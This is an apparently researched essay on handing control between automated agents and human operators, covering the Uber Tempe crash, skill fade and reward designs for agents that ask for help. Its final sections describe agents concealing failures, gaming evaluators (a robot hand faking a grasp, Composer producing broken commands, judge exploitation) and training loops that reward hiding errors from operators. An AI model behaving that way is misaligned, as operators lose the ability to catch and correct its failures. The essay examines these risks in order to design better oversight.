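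Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. During that second, the program could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the operator received no alert to do so. If full braking within the program's limits could no longer prevent a collision, the program was designed not to use it just to reduce the impact, and it relied entirely on the operator to respond.

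The operator lost most of the time before she noticed that she had to take over. Once she looked up, she started to steer within about a second, much faster than the average in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. About 19 minutes earlier on the same trip, she had taken control three seconds after the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, so she could evidently take over when alerted.

The NTSB's figures also allow a rough estimate of the time the operator would have needed. The car was 107 metres from the pedestrian when the system first detected her. At the speed it was then going, it would have travelled about 54 metres in 2.72 seconds, the average takeover time. Braking at 0.92 g, the rate that police estimated the car could achieve there, would have taken about another 22 metres. An operator who noticed the pedestrian when the system did, and took the average time to respond, could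 therefore have stopped with about 30 metres to spare. By the same calculation, the operator had to notice the pedestrian at least about 3.8 seconds before impact to stop in time. The system first predicted the collision 1.2 seconds before impact, so an alert at that point would have been far too late for an average driver to stop.

Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, the warning would have come 2.5 seconds before impact, too late for an average driver to stop. The automatic brakes would have started at 1.4 seconds, avoiding the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and reducing the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but they suggest that a second automatic system can be a better backup than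 a person when only a second or two remains.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her video-service account streamed a television show for the whole trip, although she told investigators that she had been looking at the system's own tablet. The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and too little protection against complacency.

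The conditions made complacency likely. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one less than five months before the crash (Fortune, 2019). A second person might have noticed the phone or the pedestrian, but we can't tell from one crash how often two people would have done better than one.

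### When the skill itself fades

The Tempe operator still knew how to steer, but an operator who has left a subtask to the agent for months may also have lost some of the skill to do it.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect in colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for growths that could become cancerous. An AI system can mark suspected growths on the screen. The researchers compared how often doctors found growths without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found growths in a smaller share of these unassisted examinations afterwards, as expected from Bainbridge's argument.

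The study was observational, so the decline may have other causes. The patients examined without AI in the later period could have had fewer growths to find, or the doctors could have been busier. A comparison group of doctors who never used AI, measured over the same months, would help rule out these explanations. Randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI would be better still.

Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had become used to the markings. A reminder might make them search carefully again immediately, while a doctor who can no longer recognise a small growth needs practice. Testing the doctors on recorded examinations, with a reward for each growth they found, could help separate the two explanations.

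In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to language-model agents. They review studies that associate AI use with weaker critical thinking, reduced vigilance and loss of skill, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also worry that people who learn a job with an agent from the start may never acquire the skill they need to take the work back.

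The slogan combines two effects that need different remedies. Monitoring for hours can tire an operator, but rest should help with that. An operator who no longer does the work loses skill, even if they monitor nothing. Much of the cited evidence also concerns people using AI for their own tasks. One example is initial evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which doesn't measure whether anyone became worse at catching an agent's errors.

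Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These are good reasons to expect that adapting will be harder, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt. For instance, operators who got feedback on the defects they had missed seemed to get better at finding them.

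### Warning the operator early

The best-supported way to make a handback safer is to give the operator a clear request they can hear or feel. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, a request reduced takeover time by more than half a second, and sound or vibration seemed to work much better than a visual message alone.

Current cars don't always give drivers enough time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real vehicles in situations their automation couldn't handle. When the cars left their lanes, they did so only about half a second after requesting a takeover, less than the fastest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' data.

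Requesting a takeover too early also causes problems. Drivers may treat the request as a false alarm, and very long warning times don't improve safety much. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer. A driver holding a phone would get an earlier request than one watching the road. The idea follows from evidence that takeover times vary, but Liang and colleagues say it needs more research.

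A system can give an early warning only if it can predict its own failure, which Uber's program couldn't do until 1.2 seconds before the impact. A learning agent could use the novelty and risk estimates from ThriftyDAgger for this, but they would have to predict failure several seconds ahead because the cursor keeps moving while the operator gets ready.

### Showing the operator what has happened

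A display could help the operator rebuild situation awareness by showing the state of the subtask at the moment of handback. For the cursor, it might show the last 20 seconds of movement, the current drift and the direction the agent is pushing. A programming agent could list the files it has changed, the tests it has run and the problem it couldn't solve.

There is less direct evidence for giving the operator a summary than for giving warnings. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that clearer displays had reduced the harm from failures in their 18 experiments, but that was too few to rule out an effect. Research on task switching gives some indirect support. Tired people had particular trouble when they had to remember which task came next, and a summary would leave the operator less to remember.

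A summary written by the agent can also be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues point to agents that conceal failures or give misleading reasons for their actions, and they suggest checking summaries against the raw record of what the agent did. They also suggest grouping related changes so the operator can review them together. These are sensible ways to save the operator from reading a long log, but their position paper doesn't test whether they make a handback faster or safer.

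### Returning only part of the work

An operator who keeps part of a subtask may find it easier to take back the rest. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment with simulated weapons in which the computer located and identified targets, and under partial automation the pilot still controlled the weapon's release. Participants responded faster on a separate monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. This fits Onnasch and colleagues' advice to keep people involved in choosing actions.

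These results concern work that stays with the operator throughout. A designer could instead return an automated subtask in stages. The cursor agent might return sideways control first and keep correcting vertical drift until the operator has settled. The operator would have less to do during the worst seconds, but would have to know which direction they controlled. Evidence for keeping part of the work with the operator doesn't show whether a staged return is better, so an experiment would have to compare it with returning both directions at once.

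A partial return is also useless if the agent can't do the part it keeps, so it suits an agent that has lost confidence in one direction better than one whose camera has failed.

### Designs that make the operator think

Several of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals try to keep the operator mentally involved. An operator could record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. Research on other AI systems supports interrupting people's quick acceptance of recommendations, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge initial evidence that people like systems that do this less.

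This kind of friction only works if the task can wait. A programmer has time to write down what a change should do before reading the agent's version, but an operator keeping a cursor in its box doesn't, because the cursor would leave the box before they finished the sentence. Friction also slows every approval, and answering a question fifty times a day could cause the same approval fatigue as permission prompts.

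Other proposals aim to measure whether oversight is still working. The employer could plant known errors in the agent's output and give operators a break or more training when they miss them. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands shows that planted errors can reveal poor checking, but not that a break or retraining would fix it. Mitchell and colleagues also propose a new measure, which is whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that employers could use such monitoring to judge workers' performance, that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of checking well, and that careless approvals could end up in the agent's training data.

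The remaining proposals change the operator's working conditions through measures such as enforced breaks, shared shifts for long tasks, and bonuses that reward careful checking rather than output. An employer could also make sure the person who approves the work doesn't benefit from approving it. Mitchell and colleagues draw these ideas from research on fatigue and automation and recommend combining several of them, but they don't test the combination on people who supervise agents.

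### Keeping in practice

Mitchell and colleagues also want operators to do the underlying work regularly without AI. Some evidence suggests that practice helps, but most of it covers short periods. Drivers were a second faster on their second takeover, and ten minutes of manual work made people better at monitoring gauges. Neither result shows how much practice an operator needs to keep a skill for a year, or whether ordinary practice prepares them for the unusual conditions in which an agent fails. For example, an operator who practises only in slow drift could still lose the cursor in fast drift.

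The costs from the Lego experiment can be used to estimate when practice might be worthwhile. With a 10% failure rate and no monitoring cost, an attempt by the agent costs 20 on average, while the operator's own work costs 100. If the operator does one subtask in ten by hand to stay in practice, the average rises to 28. The practice lowers the average cost if, without it, each repair would cost more than 180 instead of 100.

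If the agent improves until it fails only 1% of the time, its attempts cost 11 on average, and the same amount of practice raises the average to 19.9. Practice is then worthwhile only if a repair would cost more than 990 without it. As the agent improves, an employer who looks at ordinary repair costs would have less reason to pay for practice, even though the operator gets less practice from real handbacks. Practice would still make sense for a pilot or a surgeon, whose mistakes during a rare handback can cost far more than the work.

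## What should the agent's reward contain?

In the cursor example, the reward $G$ depends only on the cursor's distance from the centre. If the agent can also ask the operator to take the stick, training on $G$ will teach it to ask whenever the operator would keep the cursor a few pixels closer to the centre, even if the operator has to abandon a radio message to do so. Missed messages don't lower $G$, so the training can't teach the agent to avoid causing them.

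### From one subtask to the joint result

A designer who cares about the whole job has to record more than the cursor's position. At each step $t$, the record could include:

- $e_t$, the error in the agent's subtask, such as the squared distance from the centre;
- $o_t$, the loss in the operator's other work, such as a missed gauge fault;
- $h_t$, the time the operator spends doing the agent's subtask;
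- $m_t$, the time the operator spends monitoring it;
- $x_t$, which is 1 if control changes hands and 0 otherwise;
- $f_t$, which is 1 if the subtask fails outright, for example because the cursor leaves its box, and 0 otherwise.

The joint reward is then

$$J = -\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(w_e e_t + w_o o_t + w_h h_t + w_m m_t + w_x x_t + w_f f_t\right).$$

The weights convert everything into the same unit. If $w_e$ is 1 and the other weights are zero, $J$ is the old reward $G$.

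The table shows invented figures for two agents over the same ten minutes. One hands the cursor back eight times, and the other hands it back twice. Each handback involves two switches, because the agent later resumes control.

| Term | Weight | Asks often | Asks rarely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor error | 1 per unit | 6 units: 6 | 10 units: 10 |
| Missed gauge faults | 5 each | 4 faults: 20 | 1 fault: 5 |
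| Operator's steering | 2 per minute | 3 minutes: 6 | 1 minute: 2 |
| Operator's monitoring | 1 per minute | 1 minute: 1 | 2 minutes: 2 |
| Switches | 0.5 each | 16 switches: 8 | 4 switches: 2 |
| Cursor leaves its box | 10 each | 0 | 1 time: 10 |
| Total cost | | 41 | 31 |

If we count only the cursor, the agent that asks often does much better, with a penalty of 6 compared with 20. It does worse on the whole job because the operator misses three more gauge faults and keeps switching tasks. This ranking depends on the weights, though. If the penalty for the cursor leaving its box were more than 20, the agent that asks often would be better overall.

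It's easy to count the same loss twice. Steering takes the operator away from the gauges. If missed faults are the only harm this causes, and $o_t$ already includes them, $w_h$ should be zero. A positive $w_h$ makes sense for harms that nobody measures directly, such as fatigue. A cursor outside its box already has a large error, so $w_f$ should cover only the damage beyond that error.

A reward term can change the agent's behaviour only if the agent can influence it and has information that helps predict it. For example, an agent that can't detect when the operator is using the radio can't learn to wait until the message is over, so a penalty for missed messages would make it ask less often even when the operator is free.

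The gate and the steering agent may also need different rewards. Most of the burden on the operator depends on when the gate switches control, so the gate needs the full $J$. Training the steering agent only on cursor error and failures may not be enough, because that agent also determines how the cursor is moving when the operator takes over. If its reward includes the operator's errors just after a handback, it can learn to slow the cursor down beforehand.

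Monitoring time is harder to include because the operator decides how much to watch. Penalising it could encourage the agent to look reliable even when it isn't.

### When each switch helps but the total gets worse

A gate that picks whoever is better at each moment can do worse than one that never switches. Suppose the penalty per step is 1.0 when the operator steers. When the agent steers, it is 0.8 in slow drift and 1.2 in fast drift, and the drift alternates at every step. Over ten steps, the total penalty would be 10.0 if either steered alone.

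If the gate always picks the one with the lower steering penalty, the steering penalties add up to $5 \times 0.8 + 5 \times 1.0 = 9.0$, but control switches nine times. At 0.3 per switch, the total is 11.7. Each switch reduces the steering penalty by 0.2 but adds a switching penalty of 0.3.

A third plan is to let the agent steer for nine steps and the operator for the last one. This is fast and needs only one switch.

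| Cost of a switch | Always pick the cheaper | Switch once, before the last step | Never switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| 0.05 | 9.45 | 9.85 | 10.0 |
| 0.15 | 10.35 | 9.95 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 11.7 | 10.1 | 10.0 |

If the penalty for each switch is below 0.1, constant switching is best. Between 0.1 and 0.2, a single switch is best, and above 0.2, it's best to leave control where it is.

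Switching is more worthwhile when drift lasts longer. If fast drift lasts for $k$ steps, giving those steps to the operator raises the total reward by $0.2k$, but the two switches lower it by 0.6. Switching therefore helps only if the fast drift lasts more than three steps, so a good gate has to predict how long the drift will last as well as detect it. LazyDAgger's pair of thresholds also reduces switching, but without making this prediction.

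### A decision process with two layers

Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, developed a program that learns when to switch. It minimises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}\left[b(s_t,a_t)+g(d_t)+u(d_{t-1},d_t)\right],$$

where $d_t$ is whoever has control at step $t$. The first cost depends on the situation $s_t$ and the action $a_t$, the second is the price of giving control to that person or machine, and the third is the switching cost.

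The switching cost depends on who had control before, so the gate has to keep track of that too. At the last step of the ten-step example, where each switch costs 0.3, whoever already has control should keep it, so the best choice differs even though the drift is the same. If the operator has control, keeping it costs 1.0 and switching to the agent costs 1.5. If the agent has control, keeping it costs 1.2 and switching to the operator costs 1.3.

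Each step has two layers. In the upper layer, the gate picks the operator or the agent, whose policy then gives a probability for each action. In the lower layer, the action changes the situation. If the program knew all these probabilities, it could find the best gate by working backwards from the last step. The lowest expected cost from step $t$ onwards, when $d$ had control before, is

$$v_t(s,d)=\min_{d_t}\Big[g(d_t)+u(d,d_t)+\sum_a p_{d_t}(a\mid s)\big(b(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[v_{t+1}(s',d_t)]\big)\Big].$$

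Here $p_{d_t}(a \mid s)$ is the chance that whoever is in control takes action $a$, and $s'$ is the next situation.

In practice the program has to learn the probabilities, and the two layers help. For the cursor, it would learn separately how often the operator pushes left in fast drift and what a left push does to the cursor. It can learn the effect of a push from the agent's pushes as well as the operator's. A standard one-layer algorithm would estimate the overall effect of choosing the operator and of choosing the agent, and couldn't share data between the two estimates.

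The program keeps a range of plausible values for each probability and plans with the most favourable ones. This makes it try options it has little data on, and the ranges narrow as it collects more. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove that the average extra cost per step, compared with the best possible gate, shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows.

The gate, a program that decides whether the human or the machine drives, was tested with a simulated car on a three-lane road. The penalty was 2 for driving on grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting another car. The machine driver had trained on roads without traffic. The "human" drivers were also programs, which chose a lane from noisy estimates of these penalties and did better than the machine in traffic. The gate learned to use the machine on quiet roads and switch to the human driver when traffic increased. When human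 control and switching carried no penalty, it used the human driver more often in heavy traffic.

The program performed about as well as a standard algorithm with one team, and much better with ten teams that shared what they had learned about the road. The single-team test used 20,000 trips of ten steps each, far more than most operators could supply, so sharing data between teams would matter in practice.

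The method assumes that neither driver's policy changes, which isn't true of a learning agent. After thousands of trips, the program would assign high confidence to an outdated estimate of how the agent drives. Giving more weight to recent trips might help, but the paper doesn't test this. The penalty for human control, $g$, also stays the same whatever the operator is doing. For the cursor, $g$ should be higher while the operator is handling a radio message, so the state would have to include the radio.

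A gate can also learn without observing individual actions. In *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti train a "manager" that observes only the situation, which team member it chose and what happened next. They test it in a grid world where agents cover one, two or three squares per move, and report that it significantly outperforms other ways of managing the team. A manager like this needs less information about each team member but, unlike the two-layer method, can't separate a member's habits from the effects of an action.

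### A penalty for each intervention

The price of human control still has to come from somewhere. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model-based Human-Agent Collaboration for Complex Task Solving*, simply subtract a fixed amount for each step that a person does. Their method, ReHAC, trains a gate for a language-model agent with the reward

$$R = T - \lambda C,$$

where $T$ is the score for the finished task, $C$ is the number of human interventions and $\lambda$ is the price of each one. At $\lambda = 0.08$, a person's help is worthwhile only if it adds at least 8 points to a score out of 100.

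The main test used questions that take several Wikipedia searches to answer. The agent was GPT-3.5, and the gate was a small Llama 2 model. In the results below, GPT-4 stood in for the person. The number of steps GPT-4 did per question can be calculated from the difference between the score and the reward.

| Who does each step | Steps by the "person" per question | Task score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
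| Agent only | 0 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Person only | 3.9 | 54.8 | 23.9 |
| Random choice | 1.9 | 42.7 | 27.3 |
| Agent decides, following a prompt | 1.4 | 40.5 | 29.3 |
| ReHAC's trained gate | 1.9 | 46.9 | 31.4 |

The random gate and the trained gate used the person for about the same number of steps, but the trained gate scored about 4 points higher, so it had learned something about when help is most useful. The person working alone had the best score by far, and that arrangement looked poor only because of the penalty of 8 points for each step the person was used.

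Feng and colleagues also tested ReHAC with real people on the same kind of question. It achieved a higher reward than random choice or the prompt, and called on people less often as $\lambda$ rose. But the people who supplied the training data could consult GPT-4's answers, so their data doesn't show how people work unaided.

ReHAC assumes that people do each step better than the agent, which was plausible for GPT-3.5 but is much less so for current models. It also applies the same penalty to every intervention, whether it takes ten seconds or ten minutes. Only the gate that decides who does each step is trained, so the agent itself doesn't improve.

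### Learning from interventions without a task reward

Designers can also use interventions to teach the agent the subtask. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) describes HACO, a method that does this without any reward for driving well. A person supervises a simulated car with their hands on the wheel and acts as the gate, taking over when they see danger.

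Whenever the person takes over, the program raises its estimate of the value of the person's action and lowers its estimate for the action the agent had chosen. It spreads these values back to earlier situations. It also predicts the penalty for future interventions. The agent learns to choose actions with a high value and a low predicted penalty, and gets a bonus for varying its actions so that it explores whatever the person allows.

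An intervention has a cost only at its first step, and the cost depends on how far apart the two actions are:

$$C = 1-\frac{a_n \cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}.$$

The agent's action $a_n$ and the person's action $a_h$ are each a list of numbers for steering and acceleration. The penalty is 0 if the two actions point in the same direction and 2 if they are opposite, as when the agent accelerates and the person brakes.

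People often react late, so the agent may already be correcting its mistake when they take over. A flat penalty would apply in full to that correction, while this formula gives it a penalty near zero. However, the formula compares only the direction of the actions, so an agent that brakes too gently in a straight line receives no penalty.

After about 50 minutes of training, the HACO agent completed 83% of drives on unfamiliar roads without help. The best conventional reinforcement learning method completed 82%, but needed a hand-written reward and about 33 times as many training steps. It also had about 2,760 safety violations during training, such as collisions, compared with HACO's 30. Agents trained with no penalty for human intervention, or with a flat penalty, completed no test drives.

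The person steered for 28% of the steps but had to watch all of them. Only one person took part in each experiment, and some tests ran only once. The agent also drove rather slowly and yielded too often. Li and colleagues attribute this to the person's habit of slowing the car to rescue it, which the agent copied.

### Treating the intervention as the reward

An emergency action is often a poor model for ordinary driving. If a person brakes hard just before a collision, the agent should learn to avoid getting that close, rather than to brake hard. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore bases the reward on when the operator intervenes, without requiring the operator's actions to be good. The step just before an intervention has a reward of −1, and every other step has 0.

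The agent maximises its total reward over time, so it learns to avoid both the last action before an intervention and the situations that lead to one. The method relies on the operator being much more likely to intervene when the agent's action is clearly worse than what the operator would have done. In the simulations, a program playing the operator typically intervened with 95% probability in those cases and 5% otherwise. The program was much better at judging actions than at performing them.

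In a simulated hopping task, where a good policy scores about 100, an operator program that scored about 15 trained an agent that scored 108. A method that imitated the operator's corrections scored 25. In a walking task, an operator that scored about 20 trained an agent that scored 103, compared with 12 for imitation. When the interventions came at random, the agents' scores fell to 75 for hopping and 19 for walking. The timing of the interventions mattered in both tasks, but much more for walking.

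Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5 mm tolerance, and succeeded every time after six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds.

In terms of the joint reward $J$, ReHAC counts the operator's work, while HACO and RLIF penalise the start of an intervention. None of them counts monitoring or missed gauge faults. HACO and RLIF also treat the absence of an intervention as a sign that nothing is wrong, but an operator may be too busy to notice a problem.

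### Rewards in levels

Some shared tasks have subtasks that depend on each other. Tao, Bowman and colleagues (2020) studied one such task in *Learn Task First or Learn Human Partner First*, using a simulated ball on a tilting bar. One partner moves the bar up and down along a rod, and the other tilts it. The lower-level subtask is to keep the bar horizontal and at the middle of the rod, and the upper-level subtask is to keep the ball at the middle of the bar.

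The robot's reward has one part for each of these three goals. Each part follows a bell curve that is highest when the position or angle is exactly right:

$$f(z) = \frac{10}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-z^2/2}.$$

Here $z$ is the distance or angle from the target. The reward is the sum of these parts, and the levels determine when each one enters the training.

In the task-first version, the robot learns both lower-level goals alone before the person joins and the reward for the ball is added. In the partner-first version, the person and the robot practise the lower-level goals together before the ball is added. In a third version, they learn everything together from the start.

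| Training order | Person moves the bar: rounds with the person / all rounds | Total error | Person tilts the bar: rounds with the person / all rounds | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task first | 6 / 31 | 0.82 | 18 / 25 | 1.61 |
| Partner first | 14 / 14 | 1.14 | 19 / 19 | 2.04 |
| Everything together | 16 / 16 | 1.24 | 24 / 24 | 6.26 |

Learning the task first gave the lowest error and took the least of the person's time, though it saved only one round when the person tilted the bar. Learning with the partner first took the fewest rounds overall. Tao and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether final performance or quick training matters more. The task-first order looks better for an operator who also has gauges to watch, because the robot can practise alone.

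The evidence is limited because each of the six results comes from a different person. How the person and robot divided the work also seemed to matter more than the training order. With every order, the error was lower when the person moved the bar and the robot tilted it, possibly because people judge position better than angle.

The formula also shows that a term can be in the reward but barely affect it. The ball can be at most 0.25 m from the middle of the bar. If $z$ is in metres, the reward for the ball's position is still 97% of its maximum when the ball is at the end of the bar, while tilting the bar by one radian (57 degrees) reduces the reward for tilt to 61% of its maximum. So the ball's position has little direct effect on the reward, even though it is the main goal. A designer who adds missed gauge faults to the cursor agent's reward should likewise check how much the total changes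 when the operator misses one.

### A price or a limit

All the rewards described so far either penalize the agent for using the operator's help or leave that help out. A designer can instead set a limit, such as three questions per task or a maximum workload.

Subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward for each question lets the number of questions vary with how much help the task needs. Suppose an agent could ask three questions, which would add 10, 6 and 2 points to the result. With a penalty of 3 points per question, it should ask the first two, whereas a limit of one question would rule out the 6-point question. On a harder task with six questions worth 10 points each, the same penalty lets the agent ask all six, while a limit of two loses 40 points. However, the penalty doesn't prevent the agent from asking the operator six questions in a minute.

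A constant penalty makes sense if every interruption does about the same harm. If the sixth does far more harm than the first, a limit on interruptions or a rising penalty is better. For example, the penalty could be 1 for the first question in ten minutes, 2 for the second and 3 for the third. Saketos and colleagues' gate has a similar effect, since the penalty for asking the experts is higher when their queue is longer.

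Limits are also easier to choose, because an operator can say how many questions they are willing to answer in an hour, but probably not how many points of task score a question is worth. However, with a limit, the agent must decide whether to save a question for later, and it gets no help once the questions run out. Having no help may be acceptable when an agent is choosing a shirt for someone, but not when the cursor is about to leave its box, so urgent requests should not count towards the limit.

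A training program can also enforce a limit on average workload by adjusting a penalty in the reward, raising it when the average is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below. Li and colleagues' driving experiments compared adjustable and fixed penalties, though for safety violations rather than workload. With one learning algorithm, violations during training fell from about 2,760 with the fixed penalty to 1,840 with the adjustable one, but test success also fell from 82% to 73%. With another, violations fell by about half and success fell from 69% to 51%. A limit on the average also allows some sessions with very high workload if others are quiet, so it can't replace a limit on what one operator has to handle at once.

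### Budgets for questions

In October 2026, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, combined a price and a limit in one objective for language-model agents. The agent should maximise $R - \lambda A$, where $R$ is the task reward and $A$ is the cost of the user's attention, while asking at most $N$ optional questions. Identity checks and confirmations that the company's rules require don't count. The attention cost is

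$$A=\sum_{q}\left[1+\left(1-\frac{r(q)}{20}\right)+\left(1-\frac{v(q)}{10}\right)\right],$$

where $r(q)$ is how easy question $q$ is to read, out of 20, and $v(q)$ is how useful the answer is likely to be, out of 10. Another language model gives both scores. A clear, useful question with scores of 18 and 9 costs 1.2. A confusing question that the agent could have answered itself, with scores of 10 and 2, costs 2.3.

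To check this formula, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher attention cost to be more tiring 75% of the time. Almost all of this agreement came from the usefulness score, so they seemed to mind pointless questions more than badly written ones. However, the annotators only read the conversations and didn't have to answer the questions while doing other work.

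The main experiment tested eight models on customer service and shopping tasks, with a language model playing the user. Without a limit, the models asked an average of 2.8 questions per task.

| Limit on questions | Reduction in attention cost | Loss of task reward (out of 100) | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
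| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

The total reward fell only slightly because the agents could complete many tasks without asking anything, but a limit of one removed about half of the reward that the questions had added. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a limit is better for people who would give up more than about two points of task reward to save one unit of attention.

Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention cost by only 16%. A gate that compared each question's estimated value with a price didn't reduce it at all. The gate's estimates may have been poor, so this is evidence against that gate rather than against prices in general. A limit on the number of questions works even when the agent can't judge their value. The best limit varied by model. At a price of three points per unit, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B did best with a limit of two or three questions,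 and the other five models did best with a limit of one.

In a separate test on research questions, limiting the agent to asking one to eight times reduced the attention cost by only 16% and lowered reward by 3.1 points. Unlimited asking did at least as well at the same attention cost, so a limit that works for shopping may be wrong for research.

A policy that asks more questions can have a lower total cost, even when that cost includes the operator's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that can look for an answer themselves or ask a person with limited attention. If the agent has other useful work to do while it waits, it should stop searching sooner and ask. Asking early may also be worthwhile if the agent can withdraw the question after finding the answer itself. In simulations with four tasks sharing one person, allowing withdrawal reduced the lowest achievable cost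 by 2.6% to 4.8% on average. In 19% to 34% of cases, the lower-cost policy also required more answers from the person.

### Training an agent to ask

Zhang and colleagues' agents followed prompts and didn't learn from the objective. Yang and colleagues trained their agents with a small penalty for deferring to an expert, and the agents deferred less often as they improved. Trinh and colleagues wanted their agent to ask more good questions. Their benchmark removes necessary facts from software tasks and database queries, and they trained Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 120 tasks of each type.

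The agent gains 0.3 for each question about a missing fact and loses 0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or already resolved. At the end, it gains a bonus equal to the share of missing facts it asked about. If four facts are missing and the agent asks about three of them and also asks two irrelevant questions, its reward is $3 \times 0.3 - 2 \times 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45$. The reward has no term for whether the finished program or query works, though the agent's success rate improved too.

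This reward strongly encourages asking. With four missing facts, a new relevant question adds $0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55$ to the reward. If a question has probability $p$ of being relevant, asking raises the expected reward when $0.55p > 0.1(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above about 15%. That may suit a model that asks too little, but an operator busy with the gauges might get five or six pointless questions for each useful one.

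Useful questions also take the operator's time, but this reward doesn't account for that. If we subtract 0.2 for every question, asking increases the agent's expected reward only when $0.65p > 0.3$, so the required chance of relevance rises to about 46%. The 0.2 is arbitrary. To set it properly, researchers would have to measure how much worse operators do at their other tasks when they stop to answer a question.

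## How can a reward for needing less help make the handover unsafe?

An agent that loses reward for each intervention, as in HACO and RLIF, can get more reward in training if it fails less often or if the operator notices fewer of its failures. Avoiding an intervention raises the reward by the same amount in both cases. ReHAC and *UniIntervene* (2026), a method for training robots, are less exposed to this problem because they subtract the penalty for human help from a separate task reward. But that protection disappears if the task reward depends on the same operator noticing failures.

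### The missing penalty

Suppose the agent succeeds at a subtask nine times out of ten. Asking the operator first always prevents a failure but loses 1 point. If the agent acts without asking and fails, the loss is 5 points when the operator catches the failure and 50 when nobody does. The training program can only penalize failures that somebody notices, so it subtracts 1 point from the reward for a request and 5 for a caught failure, but nothing for an uncaught one.

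If the operator catches a share $q$ of the failures, the average cost of acting without asking is

$$\text{recorded} = 0.1 \times 5q, \qquad \text{true} = 0.1 \times \big(5q + 50(1-q)\big).$$

| Share of failures caught | Recorded cost of acting | True cost of acting | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 1.40 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 3.65 | 1 |

The agent is right to act alone when the operator catches every error, but it should ask for help once the operator catches less than about 89% of them. Training teaches it not to ask, however few errors the operator catches, because the recorded cost of acting never reaches 1, the level at which training would favor asking. The recorded cost also falls as the operator watches less closely, even though the true cost is rising.

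A less reliable agent would learn to ask for help, but only at a much higher chance of failure than it should. If the operator catches 80% of failures, asking is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above about 7%, but the trained agent asks only above 25%. If the operator catches 30%, asking is worthwhile above about 3%, but the agent asks only above about 67%. If the operator catches less than a fifth of failures, the agent won't ask even when it is certain to fail.

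The operator's records are misleading too. If the agent still fails 10 times per 100 attempts but the catch rate drops from 80% to 30%, the number of recorded failures drops from eight to three. An operator who mistakes this drop for progress has a reason to check even less.

So far the agent has not affected the catch rate. If something it does happens to make failures harder to notice, and the catch rate drops from 80% to 30%, its average reward rises by 0.25 while the true cost rises by 2.25. Training would then reinforce that behaviour, although nobody intended it.

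### The training loop

Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could become a cycle. An alert operator examines a plan and may refuse it, while a tired one approves it if the explanation reads well. If developers treat approvals as successes and train on them, the agent learns to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Operators are then less likely to check carefully, so the next round of approvals is even less useful as training data.

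They call this a "potential" feedback loop, and their paper doesn't test it. There is evidence for some of its links, though. The gauge experiments and the test with dangerous commands suggest that people check less over time. Developers also train agents on users' reactions. Cursor, which makes programming tools, does this with its coding agent, Composer. According to a summary on daily.dev, the company turns real interactions into rewards and releases a retrained version every five hours. At one point Composer learned to produce broken commands, which avoided negative rewards until Cursor started counting them as failures. People were using the product while this penalty was missing, but it was missing because of how the company scored commands rather than because users were tired.

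There is also good evidence that an agent can learn to exploit what its evaluator fails to see. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a 2017 case in which people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping an object. They watched from a single camera angle, and the agent learned to appear to grasp the object without doing so.

*CriticHack* (2026) measured a similar effect in robots whose reward came from AI models that judge images. The robots had to open a drawer and leave a distractor alone. Training on either the true outcome or the learned judges made them succeed more often, but training on the judges also made them fail more often by going for the wrong object. With one judge, the rate of these failures was about 9 percentage points higher than with the true reward (p = 0.008), and further training runs showed the same pattern. The success rate alone would have shown only the improvement.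 Training on that judge had changed the policy about as much as training on rewards that didn't have this effect, so the amount of training probably doesn't explain the difference.

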